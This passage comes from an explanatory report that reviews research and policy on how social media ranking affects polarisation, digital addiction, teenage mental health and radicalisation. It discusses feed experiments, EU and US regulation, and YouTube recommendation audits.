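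In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed how much hostility people saw, rather than whose posts they saw. Their browser extension sent each participant's X feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight traits, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to working with the other side. A post with at least four traits counted as hostile. Before the intervention, such posts made up about a tenth of the average participant's feed.

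Two experiments ran side by side in the summer of 2024. One, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random half of them. The other, with 529 people, added an average of about 11 hostile posts a day from the participant's own political side. Both changes lasted a week. Afterwards, people who had seen less hostility rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did, and people who had seen more rated it 2.48 degrees colder.

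Each estimate has a wide margin of error that only just excludes zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because the two changes had opposite effects of similar size. Most participants did not notice any change to their feed, so they were probably not telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so it cannot show whether the effect lasted. Changes in anger and sadness appeared only in the answers people gave while scrolling.

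A platform could adopt this kind of ranking immediately, but a government would find it harder to require, because opposing cooperation with the other party is a lawful and sometimes sensible opinion. The four-trait requirement reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Stray and colleagues tested a gentler approach for much longer, up to six months around the 2024 election. They randomly assigned 9,386 Facebook, Reddit and X users to either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative favoured posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another also ranked insults and outrage lower. A third replaced political posts with ones that both Republicans and Democrats were likely to find valuable.

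On average, the five alternatives narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees and reduced a broader index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. Participants used Facebook and Reddit slightly less but X slightly more, so a less divisive feed does not necessarily reduce use of a platform. They also reported somewhat worse experiences on the platforms, even though the redesigns were meant to help them. Support for partisan violence did not detectably change. A shift of 1.5 degrees may be too small to affect it, but the result does not support the claim that reducing partisan dislike makes democracy safer.

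The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the ordinary feeds on their phones. The measured effect was therefore probably smaller than it would be if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. However, most participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and many dropped out before the surveys ended, although Stray's team found no sign that this had biased the comparison.

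### Switching X's algorithm on

When Gauthier and colleagues switched X users from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one, the users' opinions moved to the right but their dislike of the other party did not change. These users were 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably.

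A move to the right polarises opinion only if it widens the gap between people's views. The change here seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views stayed much the same, but the sample was too small to be sure. If the pattern is real, X's algorithm pushed the parties' opinions further apart without making their supporters dislike each other more.

The algorithm showed users 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological feed did. Users followed some of these activists, and their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to the algorithm.

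### How the results fit together

The findings conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the effects are nearly the same size. Allcott and colleagues reported a fall of 0.031 standard deviations as no significant effect, while Stray and colleagues reported a fall of 0.027 as a reduction. Each team followed the rules it had set in advance.

The experiments also changed the feed in different ways. A chronological feed on Facebook contained less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy news, and the effects of these differences may have cancelled each other out. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they suspected of causing hostility. About a third of the posts their participants saw were political, a far larger share than the typical American Facebook user saw in 2020, so there were more political posts to move.

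Timing also matters, because people who have used an algorithm for years keep following the accounts it led them to. That may explain why switching it off did not change political opinions, but it cannot explain the null results for dislike, which did not change on X whether the algorithm was switched on or off. Switching on a whole algorithm probably changes too many things at once to affect dislike, since it brings more entertainment as well as more activists.

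So the null results from 2020 are good evidence that a few crude changes, which critics had recommended for years, would not have made American politics less hostile that autumn. The later experiments suggest that ranking has a small effect on hostility, and the 2020 results are not evidence that it has none.

### Are platforms the main driver?

Small effects in experiments could still be part of a large effect on society. Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, makes this case with rough arithmetic in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* The 2020 feed experiments could have missed an effect of up to about 0.03 standard deviations, while affective polarisation in the United States has grown by 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. But each experiment altered only part of one platform for a few months, for one person at a time. Cunningham guesses that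 the full effect of social media might be 10 or 20 times larger, or as much as 0.3 to 0.6 standard deviations.

If polarisation had grown at a steady rate, about 0.4 of the 1.1 would have come in the last 15 years of that period, when most Americans joined social media. On these figures, platforms could be responsible for all of the recent growth or none of it. The multiplier is a guess, however, and one piece of newer evidence suggests it isn't very large. Stray's changes ran for months but had about the same effect as Piccardi's, which ran for a week. The two teams changed different things, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the effect on an individual keeps growing.

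Cunningham doubts that social media is the main cause of polarisation, because polarisation in America had been rising for 20 years before social media existed. Cable television and talk radio were already spreading partisan anger, and they still are. Much of the increase since 2014 has been among people without internet access.

The pattern by age is similar. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2017) combined eight measures of polarisation and found that it had grown more among Americans over 65 than among those under 40, who were far more likely to use social media. This is strong evidence against the simplest theory, that people become polarised by using social media themselves, but weaker evidence against an indirect effect. Bail and colleagues note that journalists have come to rely on Twitter for news and as a guide to public opinion, so an 80-year-old who has never used Twitter may still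 see television coverage of what people say there.

*Cross-country trends in affective polarization* (2024) compares 12 rich democracies over four decades. Polarisation rose fastest in the United States, rose more slowly in five other countries, and fell in six, including Germany and Sweden. Germans and Swedes also use Facebook and YouTube, and if platforms were the main driver everywhere, polarisation should have risen in most of these countries once people joined.

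Platforms might still increase hostility where conditions already favour it, as VK seems to have done for hate crime in Russian cities with strong support for nationalists. A two-party system with partisan television may be one such condition. Platforms could also have slowed the decline in polarisation in Germany, which a national trend would not reveal. But if their effect depends so heavily on other conditions, it is hard to call platforms the main cause. On present evidence, social media probably adds to affective polarisation in the United States but probably does not account for most of it. The evidence for other countries is too limited to support the same conclusion.

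### What short experiments cannot settle

Longer versions of the same experiments would not settle the question, because the largest effects of platforms may not come through individual users' feeds. If angry posts reach more people, politicians and news organisations have a reason to produce more of them, which affects everyone, including people in the control group. Partly for this reason, Stray and colleagues expect a change across a whole platform to reduce polarisation more than their own experiment did. Their expectation is reasonable, but nobody has measured the difference.

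A few weeks away from social media cannot undo years of use. All of these experiments recruited adults, and growing up with an algorithmic feed may have a different effect.

Platforms also change faster than researchers can publish studies of them. The political scientist Kevin Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that nobody can repeat the 2020 experiments, because the Facebook and Instagram of that year no longer exist. Under pressure from TikTok, Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in 2021, after the experiments had ended and two years before their results came out.

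A better test would assign whole regions to different rankings for several years and track what politicians and newspapers do as well as how voters feel. Only the platforms could run it, and a regulator would probably have to make them do so.

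## Digital addiction

People use the word "addiction" for at least four kinds of social media use, only one of which is an illness. Hours of use alone don't distinguish them. Suppose four people each spend three hours a day on TikTok. Ana has lost a job because of it, has tried several times to stop, and feels wretched without her phone. A psychiatrist would want to know whether she has a clinical addiction. Ben opens the app out of habit every time he waits for a bus, without deciding to. Carla means to watch for an hour each evening and regrets the other two, so she has a self-control problem. Dev is at home recovering from an operation, enjoys the videos, and would choose the same three hours if he planned his day in advance.

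Economists define addiction as a habit combined with a self-control problem (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026, *Digital addiction*). A habit, in this sense, means that using something today makes a person use more of it later. A self-control problem means that people plan to cut down in future but fail when the time comes. Smokers usually have both. A habit alone may do no harm, as with practising the piano, which also makes people more likely to play next month. But if someone already watches more video than they intended, the habit increases their overuse the next day.

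### What doctors recognise

The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, includes gaming disorder. To be diagnosed, patients must have lost control over their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and continued despite harm, normally for at least 12 months and with serious effects on their lives. The DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, recognises gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction but lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition that needs more research. Neither manual lists a disorder for social media use.

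Ana might still be ill without an official diagnosis, because diagnostic manuals change slowly. American psychiatrists moved gambling into their manual's chapter on addictions only in 2013. But without an official diagnosis, there is no agreed threshold for digital addiction, so estimates of how many people are addicted vary widely.

In a study published in 2025, the psychologists Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 American adults who used Instagram whether they felt addicted and whether they had symptoms such as failed attempts to cut down. In a 2022 survey of adolescents in 44 countries, the World Health Organization's European office counted those with at least six of nine symptoms as problematic users. Allcott and his co-authors asked roughly 2,000 American adults how often they experienced each of 16 signs of phone addiction.

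| Respondents | Test | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American adults on Instagram | Agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted | 18% |
| The same adults | Had enough symptoms to be at risk of addiction | 2% |
| Adolescents in 44 countries | Had at least six of nine symptoms | 11% |
| American adults with smartphones | Often or always had at least one sign of severe addiction | 41% |
| The same adults | Often or always had at least one sign of moderate addiction | 84% |

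The 84% figure is nearly useless as a measure of illness, because one of the signs is checking the phone immediately after waking, which more than 70% of respondents did often or always. The gap between 18% and 2% is more informative, and suggests that most people who call themselves addicted mean something closer to Ben's habit or Carla's regret. Anderson and Wood also found that prompting people to think of their use as an addiction made them feel less able to control it, so using the word carelessly may itself do some harm.

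The figure for adolescents is higher, at 11% in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. That is a lot of children, although the survey used a questionnaire and no doctor examined them.

### Paying people to stop

Researchers can study overuse without deciding who is ill. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested separately for habit and self-control problems (*Digital Addiction*, 2022). Their participants installed an Android app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

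To test whether use is habit-forming, the economists paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group reduced its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, it was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction therefore persisted without payment, as one would expect if use is habit-forming.

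To test for self-control problems, the economists let another random group set daily limits for each app, starting the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of the group set them, and use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks, which people without self-control problems would have no reason to do.

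The economists then put these results into a model of how people choose, and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, cause 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day for someone who now spends 155. This is more than twice the 22-minute fall that the limits produced, perhaps partly because people consistently underestimated how much they would use their phones and so would have set their limits too loosely. The 48-minute estimate also depends on the model being right, whereas the 22-minute fall was measured directly.

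Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%. This is an argument for tools that people can choose for themselves, since a uniform cap would interfere with the enjoyment of people who have little trouble with self-control in order to help those who have a lot.

The participants had responded to Facebook adverts, and their average age was 34. The estimate rose when the economists reweighted the sample to resemble the American population. The study has no data on anyone under 18, and short videos have become far more common since 2020.

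People who were paid to use the apps less scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, mainly because they could concentrate better. The changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance. For most people, overuse seems to waste time and attention more than it harms health. Allcott and his co-authors put the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. They compare this with estimates that each large platform gives Americans benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

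### Users who want everyone to leave

Those estimates of benefit come from asking people how much money they would want for giving up a platform while everyone else stays. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) argue that the answers measure more than enjoyment, because a student who is the only one to quit TikTok also misses the jokes and plans that everyone else shares there. A high price could mean that the student enjoys TikTok, or that being the only one without it is miserable.

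In experiments with American college students, researchers asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while others kept using theirs. They also asked how much it would be worth to the student if all the participants at their university deactivated together. The students had a financial reason to answer honestly. In the 2023 version of the study, they wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok on their own, but would have paid $28 for all the participants, themselves included, to leave. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $10.

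The average student is $28 worse off in a world where everyone uses TikTok than in a world without it. Leaving while everyone else stays would make that student another $59 worse off, which explains why students keep using it.

| Situation | Value to the average student |
|---|---|
| Nobody uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses TikTok | −$28 |
| Everyone except this student uses TikTok | −$28 − $59 = −$87 |

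Each student does better by staying on the platform, although on average students would prefer that it did not exist. This trap does not depend on weak self-control. A student who never watches longer than planned can still be caught in it, and someone with no friends on the app can have a serious self-control problem without being trapped by other people's use.

Correcting for overuse reduces a platform's apparent value, whereas correcting for the trap can make it negative. Allcott's estimate of the loss from poor self-control comes to about $6 over four weeks. Subtracting that from the $59 at which students valued TikTok leaves $53, so the platform still looks beneficial. Taking account of the people left out turns the $59 into −$28. The comparison is rough because the samples and apps differ.

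The remedies also differ. A time limit helps Carla, but it doesn't help a student who stays on TikTok because her friends are there. She needs her friends to leave too. An American campaign called Wait Until 8th uses this kind of group commitment to delay smartphones. Parents promise not to buy their child one until the end of eighth grade, at about age 14, and the promise takes effect only once ten families with children in the same grade have signed.

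The $28 figure warrants caution because the students were guessing what a campus without TikTok would be like, and they valued each platform separately. Some may have been happy to lose TikTok because they would still have had Instagram, in which case the figures do not show that they want a world without social media.

### The dispute over teenagers

Most of the political pressure concerns teenagers, whom neither experiment was designed to study. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media replaced play and time with friends between about 2010 and 2015, and that this caused a sharp rise in anxiety, depression and self-harm, especially among girls. He lists addiction as one of four harms from phones, along with lost sleep, less time with other people and fragmented attention. He recommends no social media for children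 under 16.

The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing the book in Nature, replied that researchers had looked for large effects for years and had mostly found small, mixed or no associations. She thinks existing problems often lead young people to use social media more, or differently, rather than the reverse. Haidt answers that girls' mental health worsened in several countries at about the same time, which American explanations such as school shootings or the opioid crisis cannot account for. He also says that experiments on individuals miss the main harm, because a girl who gives up Instagram alone is cut off from friends who are still on it.

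The table above partly supports Haidt's last point, since the worst outcome for students was leaving while others stayed. But that point also makes his theory hard to test, because a trial's failure to find a benefit could always be because it removed too few people. In January 2026, researchers in Bradford, in northern England, announced a trial that addresses this problem by restricting social media for whole school year groups.

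Recent studies of time spent on social media have produced conflicting results. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children and found that when a child used social media more than usual, more symptoms of depression tended to follow a year later. An increase in symptoms did not tend to precede an increase in use, which counts against Odgers' explanation. But University of Manchester researchers, who followed about 25,000 English pupils aged 11 to 14 for three years, reported in January 2026 that heavier use did not predict later anxiety or depression. Neither team could control how much the children used social media, so other factors in their lives may explain either result.

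The randomised evidence comes from adults. In the experiment that paid people to stay off Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 American election, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for those who stayed off Facebook and by 0.041 for those who stayed off Instagram. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25, which is consistent with Haidt's concern about girls. The study of Facebook's arrival at American colleges also found a modest worsening in students' mental health. These effects are too small on their own to explain a large rise in teenage depression.

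Compulsive use may matter more than time spent. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 American children from about the age of ten, using data from the same long-running survey as Nagata. Each year the children were asked whether they felt upset when they couldn't use social media or had tried and failed to cut down. Those whose symptoms steadily worsened were about twice as likely to report suicidal behaviour as those with few symptoms. Total screen time at the start of the study did not predict suicidal behaviour.

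This is a good reason to stop measuring harm by hours of use, but it does not establish cause and effect. One item on the questionnaire is whether children use social media to forget about their problems, and an unhappy child is more likely to say yes. The questionnaire therefore partly measures the distress it is supposed to predict.

Some harm to teenagers doesn't depend on how long or how compulsively they use a platform. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (Lubin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an internal Instagram survey that came out in a lawsuit. Over seven days, 21% of users aged 13 to 15 had seen something that made them feel worse about themselves, 13% had received an unwanted sexual advance and 11% had been bullied. Facebook had reported that only 0.08% of views were of posts that broke its rules on bullying and harassment. The survey results and Facebook's figure could both be true,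 although Lubin and colleagues treat them as a mismatch. A teenager who sees 300 posts a day sees 2,100 a week, and at a rate of 0.08%, between one and two of those would break the rules.

Haidt is probably right that social media harms some teenagers, but Odgers is right that nobody has shown it to be the main cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. The evidence is weakest on what would happen if a whole generation used social media less, which is the most important question for policy.

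### Europe turns to design

British ministers called designed addiction an "emerging challenge" in 2019, and by 2026 regulators and juries were acting on it. On 6 February 2026, the European Commission published its preliminary view that TikTok had broken the Digital Services Act. The Commission said in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and a highly personalised recommender system could harm users' well-being. It also said TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night and how often people opened it.

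The Commission thought TikTok's screen-time reminders were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and adapt its recommender. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that a TikTok spokesperson called the findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform".

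On 10 July the Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Meta and went further on remedies, asking it to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommender "less engagement-oriented" (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). Meta replied in a statement to the Associated Press that it had since introduced Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and cap daily use at 15 minutes (*Facebook and Instagram ordered to dismantle design features EU calls addictive*, 2026). This reply addresses only part of the complaint, because the Commission is also concerned about adults and criticises controls that depend on parents.

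If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine either company. In November it added a further preliminary finding against TikTok, about rabbit holes.

The case against screen-time tools is fairly strong. Allcott and his co-authors note that users can immediately override the limits built into Apple's and Google's phones. In their experiment, some participants had to wait two, five or 20 minutes before they could extend a limit. The idea is that temptation fades quickly, so a person who has to wait will make a choice closer to the one they would have made in advance. A regulator could require a delay like this without deciding how long anyone should spend online.

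The Commission's published evidence of compulsion is less clear. Time spent at night and the number of times people open an app measure heavy use, so they wouldn't distinguish Ana from Dev. TikTok could collect better evidence, for example by counting how often people set a limit and then ignore it.

It is also hard to distinguish addictive features from good ones. When researchers gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed in 2020, the users spent much less time on both platforms, so ranking increases use. But people might stay longer because the ranked posts are more interesting. Allcott and his co-authors would call a feature addictive only if people would choose in advance not to have it, and they say policy and litigation require more research on that distinction. The Commission has not published a test of this kind for infinite scroll or autoplay.

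The legal basis is also disputed. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls it "contestable" and describes the decision on Meta as largely strategic and symbolic. The Digital Services Act mentions behavioural addiction only in its recitals, so the Commission has to rely on the duty to assess and reduce serious harm to well-being. That duty seems broad enough to cover compulsive use, but a court may well want better evidence that these features cause it.

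### American juries

The same arguments have reached juries in the United States. Plaintiffs sue over product design to avoid Section 230, which shields platforms from liability for users' posts. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of Instagram and YouTube, and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to them as a child. It held Meta responsible for 70% of the harm. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. Of the thousands of social media addiction cases, hers was the first to reach trial.

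Meta had argued that the woman's troubles came from a difficult home life, and said after the verdict that teenage mental health could not be linked to a single app. Google said YouTube was a streaming service, not social media. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

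A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case brought by the state. Meta said it would appeal. The case was mainly about child sexual exploitation and misleading statements about safety, so it has little bearing on addiction, although news reports often pair the two verdicts.

A jury decides whether a company's negligence harmed one person, not whether its platform harms teenagers on average. The Los Angeles verdict is compatible with Odgers' reading of the research, because a product with a tiny average effect can still badly hurt someone. The verdict also does not show that most heavy users have a legal claim.

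The lawsuits could still change the design of platforms for everyone. Lubin and colleagues point to the settlement between American states and the tobacco companies, which included marketing limits similar to those courts had struck down in state laws. A company can agree to restrictions that the First Amendment would prevent a legislature from imposing, which matters for platforms because courts have blocked several state laws on their design. Researchers later criticised the tobacco settlement for doing too little to reduce the harm from smoking. Tobacco was also easier to study, because researchers could measure nicotine in smokers' bodies and compare people who smoked different amounts, whereas two teenagers who each spend an hour on Instagram may see entirely different things.

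### Age limits

Age limits address the collective trap in a way that design rules cannot, because they remove a whole group of friends at once. Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025, and platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to enforce it face fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January, platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts.

That number must include several accounts for many children, and perhaps some unused accounts, because Australia has only about 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. When the eSafety Commissioner surveyed parents in early 2026, many said that children who had accounts before the ban still had them. If this is widespread, the ban may exclude children who obey it from a platform that their friends still use, which is the situation in the bottom row of the earlier table. It is too soon for good evidence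 on whether the ban has improved anyone's mental health.

YouTube objected that the ban would make children less safe, because they could still watch videos without an account but would lose the parental controls attached to one. YouTube has a commercial interest in opposing the ban, but it is right about signed-out viewing. Allcott and his co-authors argue that it is unclear whether no use is better than unregulated use, because young people, particularly those who have little in common with the people around them, also gain entertainment and friendships from social media.

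Other governments have acted without waiting for the results. Britain has announced its own ban (LaCasse, *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act*). In April 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding about how Meta keeps children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram, and on 17 September it proposed a new law, the EU KIDS Act. According to Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026), the law would ban children under 13 from social media and allow those aged 13 and 14 only a limited account, set up through a parent's account, for at most one hour a day. It would also restrict infinite scroll, some reward features and night-time notifications for minors, and require the largest platforms to show that their services are safe for children before launching them.

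The one-hour cap is easy to enforce and easy for parents to understand, but it regulates time, which was a poor guide to harm in Xiao's study. A 14-year-old who spends 50 unhappy minutes comparing her body with other people's would be within the limit.

### The Digital Fairness Act

For adults, the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet. The European Parliament and the member states had yet to take positions on the Digital Fairness Act, which would apply 12 months after it came into force (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026).

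The proposal would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, which dates from 2005. Consumer law usually protects people when they decide to buy something, and most social media is free. The new text therefore states that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The law could then treat a company that manipulates someone into scrolling for another hour much like one that manipulates them into a purchase. This fits Carla's problem better than a law about systemic risk, because nobody has to show that her scrolling endangers society.

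Article 17 names autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and certain interactions with AI as features that can encourage compulsive use. Companies would have to let users turn these features off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered requiring them to be off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea because it would disrupt business models and users' experience. She works for the campaign group European Digital Rights and compares the off switch to cookie banners, which gave people a legal choice but made it tiresome to exercise. She also reports that 58% of those who supported EU action in the Commission's consultation wanted the features off by default, though these respondents are unlikely to be typical.

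The Commission's position is hard to reconcile with its findings against Meta, where it wanted autoplay and infinite scroll off by default. One explanation is that Meta's platforms are very large, while the new law would cover every online business, including a small language-learning app that congratulates people on a ten-day streak. Even so, the default matters a great deal. In the experiment by Allcott and his co-authors, 89% of people set limits when researchers guided them through the process, but few people use the similar tools on their phones, partly because they are buried in menus. The economists suggest a compromise in which platforms regularly prompt users to set a limit, or start them with one that they can change or remove. People who want a limit would then not have to search for the tool, and others could dismiss it on the first day.

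## Radicalisation

Radicalisation is a change in someone's beliefs, feelings and behaviour that brings them closer to supporting or committing violence for a cause. Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, divide it into two kinds. Cognitive radicalisation means supporting or justifying such violence, or being willing to use it, and behavioural radicalisation means taking part in it. Martin, an invented example, reached cognitive radicalisation when he decided that violence against the hostel was justified, and came close to behavioural radicalisation when he offered to help plan an attack.

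According to *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), the two central questions in the field are why most people in the same circumstances as those who radicalise never do so themselves, and why most people who adopt radical beliefs never act on them.

Studies of platforms often use looser meanings of radicalisation, including the following two, which did not measure violence. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) treats growing consumption of white supremacist channels as a sign of radicalisation. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts any move towards the extremes on a political issue, so a voter who comes to want a much higher minimum wage has radicalised under this definition.

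### Why future attackers are hard to identify

Political violence is so rare that even a very accurate test for it would mostly flag harmless people. Suppose that 100 people in a country of 10 million adults will commit an attack next year. The police have a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Will attack | Will not attack | Total |
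|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99,999 | 100,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,899,901 | 9,899,911 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 100,089 people flagged are future attackers, or about one in 1,100. In general, if *p* is the share of people who will attack, *s* the share of attackers the test catches and *f* the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, then

chance that a flagged person will attack = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

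When *p* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. Testing fewer people reduces the false alarms. If the police could first narrow the search to 100,000 people who justify violence, and all 100 attackers were among them, the same test would flag 90 attackers and 999 others. About 11 of every 12 people flagged would still be harmless.

About one person in 100,000 in this country is an attacker, so a survey of 10,000 people would probably include none. Studies of platforms therefore measure what people watch or think instead of whether they commit attacks.

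### The rabbit hole claim

In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She had noticed that videos of Donald Trump's rallies led to white supremacist rants, videos of Hillary Clinton's speeches to left-wing conspiracy theories, and videos about jogging to videos about ultramarathons.

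A rabbit hole is a run of recommendations that becomes narrower or more extreme as the user responds to it. Liu's team distinguishes this from a filter bubble, which need not get any more extreme. For rabbit holes to cause violence, four things have to be true:

1. The system recommends more extreme items as the user responds.
2. Users watch them.
3. Watching them changes what users believe.
4. Some of those users act on their new beliefs.

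Radicalisation can still do harm on a large platform even if few users move from each stage to the next. If one user in ten passed each of four stages, only one in 10,000 would reach the end, but on a platform with 100 million users that would be 10,000 people.

### Does YouTube recommend more extreme videos?

Whether YouTube's recommendations radicalise people may depend on the date. In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. It later said that the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations had fallen by 50%, and then reported a 70% fall for recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) points out that nobody had independently checked these claims against people's actual viewing.

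Ribeiro's team collected recommendations between May and July 2019, while YouTube was making the changes. The researchers sorted 281 political channels into three groups: the "Intellectual Dark Web", academics and podcasters who discuss subjects such as race and IQ; the "alt-lite", nationalists who deny being white supremacists; and the "alt-right", channels that promote ideas such as a white ethnostate. The team simulated a viewer who clicked on recommendations at random. When the viewer started from an alt-lite channel and followed five recommended channels, they came across an alt-right channel about one time in 25, compared with about one in 2,000 when they followed recommended videos.

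These recommendations were not personalised, because the researchers did not log in. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) argues that such audits probably underestimate the problem, since a rabbit hole depends on the software learning from what someone watches. Its remedy is to give test accounts a viewing history first. Liu and colleagues report that an audit with 100,000 such accounts found YouTube directing right-wing users to extreme content, although the videos became only slightly more extreme as the accounts followed more recommendations. Liu's team analysed transcripts of videos about gun control and the minimum wage and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

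The bots that copied real people's viewing histories from after 2019 also ended up with more moderate videos when they followed recommendations. In a second experiment, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch far-right videos and then switch to a moderate viewer's history. Far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos. A few still appeared on the homepage after 90, so someone who has lost interest in such material may keep seeing it for a while.

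YouTube recommends extreme videos to people who already watch them. In Chen's data from 2020, 41% of the recommendations beside videos from extremist channels were for other extremist channels. Recommendations for extremist channels were very rare beside mainstream news or ordinary entertainment.

### Do viewers follow the recommendations?

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube*, tracked the desktop browsing of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019. Most of this period came before YouTube's changes, so the study is a useful check on the idea that the old algorithm was much worse. It shows what people had open immediately before a far-right video:

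| Previous page | Share of far-right views |
|---|---|
| A page outside YouTube, other than a search engine | 41% |
| Another YouTube video | 36% |
| YouTube's homepage | 8% |
| A YouTube channel page | 7% |
| A search, on or off YouTube | 6% |
| Other YouTube pages | 2% |

The researchers emphasise that most views did not follow another video. But the homepage also consists largely of recommendations, so up to 44% of these views could have come from the recommender. The figure for mainstream left-leaning videos was 51%, which makes it hard to argue that the recommender had a special role in spreading far-right material.

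Far-right videos also did not become more common as a viewing session went on, and they were no more common in long sessions than in short ones. This suggests that recommendations did not draw people in step by step, though the test would miss a slower change over weeks or months.

Chen's team could see the recommendations as well as the clicks, because 1,181 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded both in the second half of 2020. The researchers used expert lists to identify "extremist" channels, such as that of the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke, and milder "alternative" ones. The second category is broad, and Joe Rogan's podcast accounted for more than a fifth of the time people spent on it. The researchers then counted rabbit holes by adding one condition at a time:

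| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| It took them to a more extreme type of channel | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They subscribed to no channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

The rate is one visit in 10,000, but 3% of American adults would be nearly eight million people. Most presumably watched only one video. The strict definition leaves out anyone who found an extremist channel through a recommendation in 2018, subscribed, and was still watching in 2020. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figures as a lower bound.

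Only 6% of participants watched any extremist videos, and 0.6% accounted for 80% of the time spent on them. 85% of the views came from people who subscribed to at least one extremist channel. Even so, watching such a video would be a far worse warning sign of violence than the hypothetical police test, because it would flag about 6% of the population.

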